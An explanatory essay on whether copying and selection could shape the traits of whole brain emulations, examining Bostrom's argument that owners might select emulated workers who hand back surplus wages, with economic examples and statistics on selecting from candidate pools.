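# Could selection shape the traits of emulated minds?

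## What are emulated minds, and how could selection act on them?

A whole brain emulation is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. The idea interests philosophers and economists largely because software is easy to copy. A firm with one excellent emulated lawyer could make ten thousand copies in a day, and its choice of lawyer would partly determine what all of them were like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson have each discussed how such choices might change the character of a whole population, for instance by filling it with minds that would willingly hand over their earnings or die for their group. Whether that could work depends first on what an emulation is and what its owner can do with it.

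### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), divides the task of emulating a brain into scanning it, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. With today's methods, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the contacts where one cell signals to another), and estimates each one's type and strength. Modellers add rules to the resulting database for how each part changes over time in response to its neighbours. A computer applies these rules repeatedly, while a simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and carry out movements.

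This plan doesn't require anyone to understand how the whole brain produces a thought. If the parts and the local rules are right, the behaviour should follow. It does assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail above the single atom, a summary of the finer processes can replace them without changing what the brain does. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

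An emulation is more than a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. By the same test, some projects now called "digital twins" would not produce emulations. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the model would not copy anyone's wiring.

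The roadmap's scale of success matters more for questions about selection than the engineering does. Its "individual" level requires an emulation to keep most of the memories and skills of the person scanned, and a higher level requires it to do that person's job. Arguments about selecting emulated workers assume that both requirements are met. They don't assume that the emulation is conscious, though consciousness may matter to the ethics of selection.

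The owner of such a program could do things to it that nobody can do to a person. The owner could save the emulation's complete state as a template and start as many copies from it as the hardware allows. Each copy would begin with the same memories, habits and intentions, and all the copies that descend from one scanned person make up a clan. The copies would start to differ at once because they would have different experiences and because, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, noise alone can make two emulations diverge. If a copy's motives drifted from those of its template, the owner could reset it by replacing it with a fresh copy of the saved state, which would also erase whatever it had learned since it started. The owner could also delete a copy or change its speed. On hardware that ran an emulation at 100 times the human rate, a year's apprenticeship would take less than four days.

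### Where the work stands

The largest complete brain map so far is of a fruit fly. Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone* (2026), announced on 3 September a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and its first release included only 104 fully checked cells out of some 16,000. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording neurons' activity has progressed more slowly than mapping their wiring. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's individual neurons at once, and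 the closest attempts, in zebrafish larvae, are mostly too slow to detect individual nerve impulses.

Running the maps is a separate problem. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that a 2024 fly model takes its wiring and number of contacts from the map, but gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Bigger simulations have less data behind them. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* (2025) reports a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe runs with as many neurons as a human brain, but class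 them as feasibility studies because there is no human wiring map to build them from. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of that report, thinks a full mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, and in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first human emulation "likely in the next few decades". This is an informed guess, but he wants the field to grow, so I would not rely on the date.

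The most important doubt for selection concerns motives. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, notes that a wiring map omits serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how nerve cells respond. In the roundworm, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can make someone calm or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing any connections. The detail that makes a mind what it is may therefore lie below the level of the nerve cell. The further down it lies, the more a scan has to capture, until the project becomes hopeless. Mandelbaum also worries, more speculatively, that if feeling depends on biology and wanting depends on feeling, emulations might want nothing and do nothing.

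The chemical objection is strong against attempts to copy a mind from its wiring alone. The rough consensus at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop was that emulation would need more than wiring, with proposals ranging from networks of spiking cells to models that also track neurotransmitter concentrations. The worry about whether emulations could want anything depends on a biological theory of consciousness that Mandelbaum does not claim to be true. Even so, an emulation with the wrong chemistry might reason like the original but have a different temperament, and selection for generosity or loyalty would have to act on temperament. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still mostly omit this chemistry.

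### What selection needs

If faithful emulations arrive, selection in the biological sense would require three conditions. The emulations must differ in some trait (variation), their descendants must tend to resemble them in it (inheritance), and those with the trait must leave more descendants than those without it (unequal copying).

Variation would come from differences in diligence, patience and generosity among the people scanned, and from the different experiences copies have once they start to run. Copying provides the inheritance. Selection also requires unequal copying, which someone, or some market, has to bring about. Deleting the emulations that lack a trait works as well as copying the ones that have it.

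The effect compounds quickly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emulations have a trait their owner wants, and in each round the owner makes three copies of each emulation with the trait for every one copy of each emulation without it. The share with the trait rises from 10% to 25% after one round, then to 50%, 75% and 90%. These four rounds could take an afternoon, compared with about a century for four human generations, if the owner can tell which emulations have the trait. Identifying them may be the slowest step. Copying also can't introduce a trait that nobody in the pool (the people or emulations available to choose from) already has.

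Copying also passes on far more than breeding does. Offspring inherit a random half of each parent's genes and nothing that either parent has learned, so breeding passes on only part of the chosen parents' advantage. The standard formula is R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents are above the average, h² is the heritability of the trait and R is the gain in the next generation. If the parents are 10 points above the average and heritability is 0.4, the offspring will be 4 points above it. A copy of an emulation inherits the original's whole adult mind, including its schooling, its professional habits and even a loyalty formed last week. If the original scored 10 points above the average, its copies also start 10 points above it, less whatever part of that score was luck on the day of the test.

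Breeding can eventually produce animals unlike any in the founding stock because it reshuffles genes, but exact copying adds no new variation. Even after a thousand rounds of copying, the most generous emulation is no more generous than the most generous one in the original pool, unless training, new scans or software changes have added something. Copying also preserves all of a mind's traits together, so an owner who picks a mind for its diligence gets its temper too.

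### Four routes to a changed population

An owner or a society could start by choosing whom to scan. This is the route closest to ordinary hiring, and it relies on differences among living people. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarises Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) as predicting that about a thousand clans, all copied from people chosen for exceptional ability, would dominate the emulated world. Hanson also expects the emulated population to be conscientious and emotionally stable, because productive people tend to be.

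Selection can act even within a single clan if owners choose which trained emulations to copy. An owner could start a thousand copies of one person, give them different teachers and different first jobs, test them all, and save the best as the new template. The copies share a genome and a childhood, so this method selects only for learned traits, which breeding could not pass on.

Competition for income can select among emulations without anyone planning it. In Hanson's picture, an emulation that gets a job offer makes a copy of itself to fill it. Emulations will take more of these offers if they are glad to have many copies, think a life with little leisure is worth living, and do not mind making short-lived copies. Those that refuse stay rare. Oesterheld describes strong selection pressure in this direction but warns that the values of emulations are very difficult to predict.

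Editing an emulation's software changes the mind itself, whereas selection only changes how common each mind already in the pool is. Hanson suggests that if engineers could adjust single features of an emulation, they could make it more thoughtful or more friendly. Such edits would change the population without selection. Authors often combine the two, and Oesterheld's list of influences on emulations' values includes both tweaking and selection.

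The distinction between selection and editing matters because they require different knowledge. To select for generosity, an owner needs a good test of generous behaviour but doesn't need to know how the brain produces it. To edit for generosity, someone has to know which of an enormous number of connections to alter, and Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation was that it could arrive without that kind of understanding. So selection could be available years before precise editing. The two can also be combined. An owner could create variation by making crude edits to many copies, then see how each one behaves and keep the one it likes.

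### Why wages would fall towards upkeep

Competition for income would be mild if emulations earned far more than they cost to run, but according to the standard argument, copying would drive their wages down to that cost. An emulation's upkeep is the price of the hardware, energy and communications it needs. Suppose that upkeep is $5 an hour, and that firms together spend $40,000 an hour on translating contracts, whatever the price per translator. With 1,000 translators, each earns $40 an hour. Anyone who holds the template of a good translator can add a copy for $5 an hour and collect $40, so the number of copies grows. At 2,000 translators the wage is $20, at 4,000 it is $10, and at 8,000 it is $5, so adding another copy is no longer profitable. This is a subsistence wage, one that only covers upkeep. The surplus, meaning what each emulation earns above its upkeep, has fallen from $35 an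 hour to zero.

High wages draw in human workers too, but raising and training a new human translator takes more than twenty years. Oesterheld contrasts this with emulated workers, which are easy to build once the first emulation exists and the hardware is cheap. As wages fell toward $5 an hour, humans whose food and rent cost more than that would lose this work. Emulations earning subsistence wages need not be miserable, since a pleasant virtual room may cost very little. Hanson describes their incomes as near subsistence "although hardly miserable".

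At such wages, small differences in attitude determine which emulated minds earn enough to keep running. Consider a translator that insists on spending a fifth of its running time at leisure. Its hardware costs $5 for every hour it runs, so it must earn $6.25 for each hour it works, but the market pays only $5. A copy that is content to work all the time covers its costs, so it can keep running without anyone preferring it for its character.

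The argument depends on competition among people who hold good templates. A firm that owned the only good translator would stop copying well short of 8,000 and keep the difference between the wage and the running cost. A clan that is better than its rivals also keeps some profit. If the next best translators need $6 of running time to do what the best do for $5, the best can charge just under $6. Cheap translation might create new demand, which would slow the fall in wages, though copies are quick to make. If hardware ran short, its price would rise until upkeep met the wage, and the gain would go to the owners of the machines. Governments could also limit copying or set a minimum wage, and Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does.

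## Would selection favour emulations that give their earnings away?

An emulation on a subsistence wage has no money to give away, so generosity cannot affect how often it is copied. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if something such as a minimum wage kept pay above upkeep, investors could fill their workforce with emulations that chose to hand the extra money back to them. Critics of this roughly page-long argument doubt both that such minds could exist and that anyone would need them.

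### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether digital workers would be slaves or free wage labourers. At a subsistence wage, a free emulation would spend everything it earned on its upkeep, and a slave's owner would pay the same bills, so neither emulation would have anything left over.

If a regulation raised free workers' pay, investors would still make the most money from workers willing to live on upkeep alone, and Bostrom suggests that they could copy the compliant ones. With the right selection, and perhaps some changes to the software, investors might get workers who "choose to donate back to their owners any surplus income", even though they would have the legal right to keep it.

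The comparison between slaves and free workers covers only income. Hanson's essay *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and a slave's owner holds all of them. A free emulation with no spare money could still refuse an order or look for another job. It could also stop giving, so Bostrom's investors would need workers whose wish to give would last.

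Bostrom expects readers to object that such minds would be hard to make, especially from emulations with ordinary human desires. He answers that engineers will presumably have perfected ways of shaping motives by then, and that an owner of emulations could get quite far just by selecting from the existing range of human characters. In his first answer, he assumes away most of the difficulty, and that answer is more about editing minds than selecting them. The second is more interesting, but he doesn't estimate how many people would give back their whole surplus or explain how an owner would recognise them.

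Bostrom's description of how owners would prepare their templates makes the requirement weaker than it sounds. The best trainees would serve as templates for millions of copies a day, and a typical copy would remember graduating at the top of its class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and listening to a rousing speech. Bostrom has loyalty and productivity in mind, but the same method could work for generosity. If the owner deletes each copy at the end of its working day, the urge to give only has to last until then. Many people who would never give away a year's savings have had an evening when they would gladly have given away a day's pay. An owner who saved a template on such an evening could start every copy in that mood.

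### What a giver is worth to its owner

The owner's incentive depends on the gap between pay and upkeep. Suppose an emulation produces $100 of work an hour, costs $60 an hour to run, and must by law receive $80, from which it pays its own upkeep. The owner makes $20 an hour from a worker that keeps its $20 surplus, and $40 from one that gives the surplus back. An owner with room for one more copy would choose the worker that gives its surplus back. At a wage of $60 there would be no surplus, and the owner would make $40 from either worker.

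| Legal hourly wage | Owner's profit from a keeper | Owner's profit from a giver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | $40 | $40 |
| $80 | $20 | $40 |
| $100 | $0 | $40 |
| $110 | −$10 | $40 |

In general, a giver is worth an extra g × (w − u) an hour to its owner, where w is the wage, u is the upkeep and g is the share of the surplus that the worker gives back. Raising the minimum wage to enrich emulated workers would therefore strengthen selection for workers who give their earnings back. At a wage of $110 an hour, owners lose money on every keeper and would run only givers.

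Competition between owners makes this worse for keepers. If all workers are keepers, any owner who sells an hour's work for less than the $80 wage loses money. An owner who employs givers can sell the same hour for $70 and still make $10, because $20 of each wage comes back. A rival who employs keepers loses $10 at that price. As more owners acquire givers, the price falls toward $60, and nobody can afford to employ a keeper at the legal wage. This happens even if no owner cares about the workers' character.

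Givers have to be nearly as good at the job as keepers. At a wage of $80, a giver that produced less than $80 an hour would be worth less to its owner than a keeper that produced $100. At $61, the giver would have to produce at least $99. Owners also have to pay for any tests or monitoring. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* points out that if emulations earned 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1% of their upkeep would use up the whole surplus. The comment is about slaves, but it applies equally to givers. In this example the surplus would be six cents an hour, which would pay for very little character testing.

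### Is the idea fanciful?

In January 2015, a reading group on the website LessWrong discussed this part of Bostrom's book. A commenter on the group's post, *Superintelligence 18*, called the idea of selecting people who would donate everything to an employer "fanciful and not very relevant", because competition would keep pay near subsistence, where there is "not much to donate". The commenter was probably Hanson, since another participant addressed the writer of a closely related comment as "Robin". The useful trait in such an economy would be being willing to copy oneself knowing that the copies will earn low wages. If a large fraction of people are willing, a willing workforce requires very little selection.

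Bostrom and his critic agree that a worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left to give, and Bostrom introduces giving back only for workers who earn more. In the wage example, the giver has no advantage at a wage of $60 and a $20 advantage at $80. The objection therefore challenges only how often Bostrom's claim about higher pay would apply.

Surpluses could arise without a minimum wage, either in a clan that outperforms its rivals or in the first years of emulation, before copying had pushed pay down. Owners would also be choosing their first templates in those years. Even a small surplus could matter if givers were easy to identify. At a wage of $62, an owner gets $40 from a giver and $38 from a keeper, and an owner who can fill every machine with copies of a single template has no reason to choose the keeper.

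Another participant disputed the word "fanciful". They argued that in any sizeable population, some people would agree to be copied with minimal or no assurances about what happened to the copies. Egoists who don't identify with their copies were the obvious candidates. In a low-wage world, people facing starvation might even consent to extensive modification of their minds. The participant asked why a search for eager donors should seem fanciful by comparison.

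The problem with this reply is that copies of an egoist are egoists too. The original may not care what happens to the copy, but the copy will be just as indifferent to everyone else, including its owner, and will keep whatever it earns. Owners who accepted the most willing volunteers would get workers who were cheap to recruit but unlikely to give their earnings away. The reply therefore mostly supports the view that low-wage copies would be easy to obtain. It supports Bostrom's argument only if owners then edit the volunteers' minds, and consent given to avoid starvation raises further problems.

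Hanson himself supplies a better defence of Bostrom in *The Future of Slavery*. He argues that the supply of workers matters much less with emulations than with people, because if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive emulation, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. Similarly, copies of one excellent accountant who gives its earnings away could staff every accounting firm in the world. Bostrom's scenario therefore remains possible even if the trait is very rare, provided that someone pays to find it and owners want it once they have found it.

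### Would owners want givers?

Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan debated a related question in 2016, whether most emulations would be slaves. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan thought that competition would lead owners to copy the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, and that this would make at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book wrong. Caplan cited Soviet nuclear scientists as an example of unfree people doing skilled work, though he accepted that slave labour under the Soviets and Nazis usually had low productivity. Hanson replied that slavery has been rare in history and that neither slavery nor docility is especially productive today. In a reply quoted at Econlib (2016), he said he had claimed only that we lack good reasons to expect most emulations to be slaves.

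In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson notes that personality researchers classify docility under passivity, which is associated most strongly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness, and also with low openness to new experience. Neurotic people tend to be less productive, and only the link with agreeableness suggests that docile people would work better in most jobs. Hanson found no data on whether buyers of slaves in the American South paid more for docile ones, though they did pay more for artisan skills.

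This evidence counts against filling an economy with meek workers, but workers need not be meek to give their earnings back. A surgeon may argue with every instruction from management and still return part of her salary because she believes in the hospital. Hanson's criticism therefore applies more to Bostrom's suggestion that investors copy "compliant" workers than to his conclusion about money. An owner who wanted the surplus would do better to look for skilled workers devoted to the firm's purpose.

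A bigger problem for Bostrom's argument is that owners have easier ways to get the surplus. Hanson describes a debt arrangement in which workers choose their own jobs and homes but must pay off a loan or hand over a percentage of their income. He thinks debt would be good enough for most emulated work, since outright slavery damages motivation. A new copy might start out owing the cost of its creation and training. In the wage example, repayments of $20 an hour would take a keeper's whole surplus, leaving the owner no reason to search for givers.

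Selection for giving earnings back to owners would matter most where the law both raised wages and stopped owners from reclaiming them by contract. Gifts would then be the main way left for owners to recover those wages. They would be hard to block, because people who are free to spend their wages are normally free to give them away.

### Would evolved minds refuse?

Clay Farris Naff, a science writer, raised a different objection in the reading group. An emulation would inherit the evolved traits of a human brain, including powerful mechanisms against what he called the "altruistic absurdity" of donating one's labour to an employer. Evolution does allow some generosity, such as helping relatives, making large donations that display status, and doing favours for neighbours who may return them. But selection works strongly against helping others at the expense of one's own genetic interests.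 Naff thought this pure altruism would remain rare even in an artificial Darwinian environment.

A participant answered that the employer might be the emulation's own clan, which would make the gift similar to helping a relative. The participant added that even if employers traded templates with one another, selection would strongly favour a worker that gave back its earnings, because it would be so valuable.

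The point about traded templates exposes the weakness in Naff's argument. In evolutionary terms, an altruistic act reduces the number of descendants the actor leaves. But if an owner decides which emulations get copied and prefers those that give their earnings back, giving increases the number of descendants, however sincere the giver is. Modern dairy cows produce far more milk than their calves need, which does some harm to their health, and the trait has spread because farmers breed from cows that have it. Naff is right that ordinary natural selection would work against such behaviour, but an owner who picks templates is doing something closer to selective breeding.

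The point about clans is correct, but Bostrom was discussing gifts to investors. If the clan owns the firm, the surplus stays in the family and can pay for more copies of the giver. In his 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman discusses whether clan members would go further and die for one another.

Naff's objection is stronger when applied to the original pool. Few living people would give their whole surplus to a company's shareholders and expect nothing in return. Some do give up their earnings for a cause. Monks and nuns who take a vow of poverty, for example, commonly turn over any outside salary to their order. In return they get food, housing, company and a purpose they share with the order. An ordinary investor could offer the food and housing, or their virtual equivalents, but might struggle to provide a shared purpose.

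### When emulations pay for their own copies

Suppose that each emulation controls its own template, pays for copies out of its surplus, and gets no reward for giving. Every dollar it gives away leaves a dollar less for hardware. For example, if keepers spend their whole surplus on copies and double in number every month, givers who send 10% of their surplus to outsiders double only 0.9 times a month. If the two groups start with equal numbers, there are 2^(−0.1t) givers for every keeper after t months. Givers make up about 30% of the population after a year and 1.5% after five years.

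The givers still multiply during this time, even as their share of the population falls. In the first year, each giver becomes about 1,800 emulations, compared with 4,096 for each keeper. Once the hardware runs out, each group can grow only by displacing the other.

The result depends on how much the givers give away. If they gave away 1% of their surplus, they would still make up about 40% of the population after five years. If they gave away everything, as Bostrom's ideal workers do, they could not pay for any copies, and after one year there would be one giver for every 4,096 keepers.

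Monthly doubling could not realistically last for five years, since sixty doublings would turn one emulation into about a billion billion. Slower growth would slow the selection in proportion. If keepers doubled once a year, a 10% gift would take sixty years to reduce givers to 1.5%. At a subsistence wage, neither group could grow, and givers would have no surplus to give away. Selection against givers therefore depends on a surplus, as does Bostrom's selection for them.

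In this example, a "keeper" is an emulation that spends its surplus on copies. An emulation that spent 10% of its surplus on a larger virtual house would fall behind at the same rate as a giver. Any spending other than on copies is a competitive disadvantage, whether it is generous or selfish.

A group's share of the population can shrink without its share of wealth shrinking. Bostrom describes clans that reproduce until their members barely survive, and others that limit their numbers and become richer per head. Sebastian Hagen pointed out in the reading group that if groups had equal resources, those that ran more emulations would contain most of the population but have less for each member. A small clan of rich philanthropists could therefore keep a good deal of influence while making up a tiny fraction of all emulations.

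### Who controls the surplus

The two examples give opposite results because different parties pay for the copies. In the wage example, an hour's work always produces $40 above upkeep. The worker and the owner get $20 each if the worker is a keeper, but the owner gets all $40 if the worker is a giver.

Suppose one firm employs only keepers and another only givers. In the first case, both owners spend all their profits on copies of their own staff, and workers may not buy copies of themselves. The firm with givers can invest $40 for each hour worked and the firm with keepers only $20, so the givers multiply twice as fast.

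If workers are allowed to buy copies of themselves, a keeper can invest its own $20 and its owner can invest the other $20, so keepers and givers grow at the same rate. But if owners spend half their profits on themselves, each keeper has $30 an hour for new copies, $20 of its own and $10 from its owner. Each giver has only the $20 that its owner reinvests, so givers grow more slowly.

How owners use their income could therefore decide the outcome. A passage from Hanson's book, quoted in Caplan's critique at Econlib (2016), describes humans living far from the emulations' cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the emulated economy. Owners like these would spend much of what givers returned to them on their own comfort, and less on making copies. An owner with a fixed number of machines would still prefer to run givers on them rather than keepers.

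### Gifts to owners, clans, strangers and charities

How a gift affects the giver's numbers depends on how much of the benefit returns to givers. Let k be the growth that givers gain, relative to keepers, from each dollar they donate, divided by the growth they would have gained by spending that dollar on copies. If givers donate 10% of their surplus, they grow by 0.9 + 0.1k doublings each time keepers double. The figures below again assume monthly doubling and equal starting numbers.

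| Return on each donated dollar (k) | Givers' share after one year | Givers' share after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 89% |

When the gift goes to an owner, k varies widely with how the owner uses it. It is close to zero if the owner is a retired investor who spends the money, about 1 if the owner uses every donated dollar to make more givers, and higher if the owner also replaces keepers with givers.

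A gift to the clan should return about one unit for each unit given, without anyone planning it, because the clan spends the money on copies that share the giver's disposition. The return could be higher if the clan used the money better than the member could alone, for example by retraining copies whose trade had collapsed. If some members' motives drifted, they might take without contributing, and the clan would need a way to notice them. This selection would favour generosity toward one's own copies but do little for anyone else.

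Gifts to strangers usually bring the giver nothing in return. Even if the strangers are emulations that spend the money on copies, the gifts add the same amount to both groups' growth as long as givers and keepers are equally likely to receive them, so the gap of 0.1 doublings a month remains. Givers gain on keepers only if their gifts go mainly to other givers, which requires them to recognise one another.

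Giving to most charities would have the same effect as giving to strangers. Money that feeds poor humans leaves the emulated economy, and research that makes hardware cheaper helps emulations that keep their earnings as much as those that give them away. But a charity could also employ emulations. Its staff might return $20 of an $80 wage because they believed in its work. The charity could then undercut commercial rivals and use the income to run more copies of the same staff. This seems the most plausible form of Bostrom's scenario, since people who would give to a cause are surely easier to find than people who would give to shareholders.

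Charitable emulations could also postpone their gifts. A clan that invested its whole surplus in copies for five years before donating would not fall behind clans that keep their earnings during that time. But after five years of experience and many rounds of copying, its members might no longer want to donate.

### When would reputation or reciprocity repay a gift?

Hanson predicts in his book that emulations, like people today, will be eager to show that they support pro-social norms. A visible gift could then pay for itself by attracting customers or allies. An emulation that gives away 10% of its surplus can keep pace with those that give nothing if its surplus is about 11% higher than theirs. If upkeep is $60 an hour and the wage is $80, it would have to earn about $2.20 more an hour, or less than 3%. At a wage of $62, it would need only 22 cents more. Customers might well pay that much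 more for an accountant whose generosity they took as a sign of honesty.

An emulation that gives away its entire surplus can't benefit from a premium, because it would give that away too. Reputation can support a habit of donating a tenth of the surplus, but it can support giving all of it back, as Bostrom describes, only if the owner responds by making more copies of the emulation.

Copying also changes who is rewarded for generosity. Bostrom expects that many emulations might live for only one subjective day, and nobody can return a favour to a copy that no longer exists. But all the copies made from one template (a clan) start out with the same character, so customers could treat them as a single supplier. One copy's behaviour would be evidence about thousands of others, so its generosity could bring work to the whole clan and its theft could lose work for all of them. A clan would therefore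 have more reason than a single person to protect its reputation, provided that customers could tell which clan they were dealing with.

Reciprocity requires the parties to meet again, remember what happened, and be able to stop helping. Two clans could meet these conditions if they kept records that outlasted their individual members. A clan of translators might pay a clan of lawyers' hardware bills when the lawyers had little work, expect the same in return, and stop helping if the lawyers didn't reciprocate. A worker giving back to its owner is in a much weaker position if the owner controls the template, because the owner can take the donation, repay nothing, and start a fresh copy that is just as eager to give and has no memory of the unpaid favour.

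## How much could be achieved by choosing which people to emulate?

Bostrom thought that an owner could get quite far by selecting from the existing range of human characters, but he didn't say how far. The answer depends on how many people the owner can choose from and what else the owner wants from the same person. For example, an owner who wants a generous surgeon also needs her to be good at surgery, which leaves fewer people to choose from.

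### How good is the best of 10,000 candidates?

Statisticians use standard deviations to measure how unusual someone is. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a member of a group and the group's average. IQ tests, for example, have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. Many human traits roughly follow a bell-shaped curve called the normal distribution. On that curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, 2.3% are more than two, and one in 740 is more than three.

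If an owner tests ten people for a normally distributed trait and picks the best, the expected result is 1.54 standard deviations above average. The median result is slightly lower, at about 1.5, because each candidate has a 93.3% chance of falling below that mark and the chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%. For a pool of 100, the expected best is 2.51 standard deviations above average, which is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws tabulated in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026). Simulations in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

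Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore helps less than the one before. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds almost a full standard deviation to the expected best, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. Even with 10 billion candidates, more than the number of people alive, the expected best is 6.45 standard deviations above average. On the IQ scale, the best of 10,000 would score about 158 and the best of 10 billion about 197, though nobody has checked that the bell curve still holds so far from the average.

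### The price of a rare trait

An owner who wants a giver (a worker that hands back its surplus) also wants one who is good at the job. Suppose for now that generosity and productivity are independent. If one person in ten would be a giver, a pool of 10,000 contains about 1,000 givers, and the most productive of them should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If only one in 1,000 would be a giver, the pool contains about ten, and the most productive should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. That is about 2.3 standard deviations below the most productive person the owner could expect to find in the whole pool.

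We can test whether that is a good bargain using the earlier example, in which upkeep is $60 an hour and the legal wage is $80. We assume that the average candidate produces $100 an hour and each standard deviation of productivity adds $10.

| Whom the owner copies | Candidates | Expected productivity of the best | Owner's hourly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best worker, a keeper | 10,000 | 3.85 | $58.50 |
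| Best giver, if 1 in 10 gives | 1,000 | 3.24 | $72.40 |
| Best giver, if 1 in 100 gives | 100 | 2.51 | $65.10 |
| Best giver, if 1 in 1,000 gives | 10 | 1.54 | $55.40 |

With these figures, looking for givers is profitable if they are one in 100 but not if they are one in 1,000. If the wage is only $62, a giver is worth only $2 an hour more, so the owner would do better with the best keeper unless about half of all candidates were givers. This supports the view of a commenter on *Superintelligence 18* that common traits would need little selection, since cutting the pool from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers the expected best only from 3.85 to about 3.68.

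The larger the pool, the less skill an owner gives up by requiring a rare trait. If an owner could choose among 8 billion people, requiring a trait found in one person in 1,000 would leave 8 million candidates, and the expected skill of the best one would fall from about 6.4 to about 5.3 standard deviations above average. That loss is worth roughly $11 an hour, less than the $20 surplus. But real pools would probably be small, because few people might volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain, and many jobs need years of training. If a medical specialty has 5,000 practitioners and one in 50 agrees to a scan, the pool is 100 people. On average, one of them would have a trait found in one person in 100, and an owner who required that trait would have to take that person regardless of their skill at medicine.

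Each added requirement also reduces the number of suitable people. Matt Cederholm, commenting on a post by Caplan (2016), suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. He thought that such people surely exist, and they probably do. But an owner might also want someone who is emotionally stable and doesn't mind making short-lived copies. If one person in ten meets each of these three requirements, and the traits are independent, only one in 1,000 meets them all.

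Owners could avoid some of this loss by scanning the most productive candidate, regardless of character, and then selecting for generosity among copies trained differently. But those copies would differ only in what experience can change in an adult, which may not be much.

### What if generous people are better or worse workers?

Generosity and productivity are probably not quite independent. A correlation measures how closely two traits go together, from −1 to 1, with zero meaning that neither helps to predict the other. The most generous 0.1% of people average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in generosity. If generosity and productivity correlate at 0.2, these people should average about 0.2 × 3.4, or 0.7, standard deviations above the mean in productivity. The most productive of ten such people would then be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the 1.5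 expected if the traits were independent. If the correlation is −0.2, the most productive of ten would be only about 0.8 above.

Correlations this weak would be hard to notice in daily life, but they could change the owner's decision. In the table, a giver found in one person in 1,000 earned the owner $3.10 an hour less than the best keeper. With a correlation of 0.2, the giver would earn the owner about $3 more.

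Even if generosity and productivity were strongly correlated, the most generous candidate need not be the most productive. Gwern calculates that two traits must correlate at about 0.91 for there to be an even chance that the same person out of 100 ranks first on both. Among a million candidates, the same person is very unlikely to rank first on both even at a correlation of 0.95. People near the top on one trait will still usually be well above average on the other. But an owner who insisted on the most generous candidate would give up a lot of productivity. A sensible owner would require only enough generosity to secure the surplus, then choose on productivity.

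### How much does an imperfect test lose?

So far the owner has known exactly how generous and productive everyone is. Suppose instead that the owner has to rely on a generosity test whose scores correlate at 0.5 with the real trait. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average can then be expected to be half a standard deviation above average in generosity. The top scorer of 10,000 people should score about 3.85 standard deviations above average but be only about 1.9 above average in generosity. According to Cook's table, an owner with a perfect test could expect to do as well by testing 23 people.

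People who screen embryos face a similar difficulty, because a genetic score only partly predicts a trait. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues therefore measure the gain from screening as the difference in the trait itself between the top-scoring embryo and the average one. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expect moderate effects at first and larger ones over several generations. But exact copying adds no new variation, so an owner who keeps choosing from the same scans can at best correct earlier mistakes.

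Test errors matter most when the trait is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 would be a giver, and a test correctly classifies 95% of givers and 95% of keepers. In a pool of 10,000, it would pass nine or ten of the ten givers, along with about 500 keepers. An owner who copied one of those who passed at random would get a giver about 2% of the time. A second test of the same quality would raise that to about 27%, and a third to 87%, provided the tests' errors were independent. They might not be, because a keeper who deliberately pretends to be generous could pass all three.

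### What could an owner learn by testing copies?

Caplan argued that employers would have excellent information about what emulations can do, because they could create a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and see what they accomplished. He was discussing ability, but an owner could also test whether each copy would give its surplus back if offered the chance.

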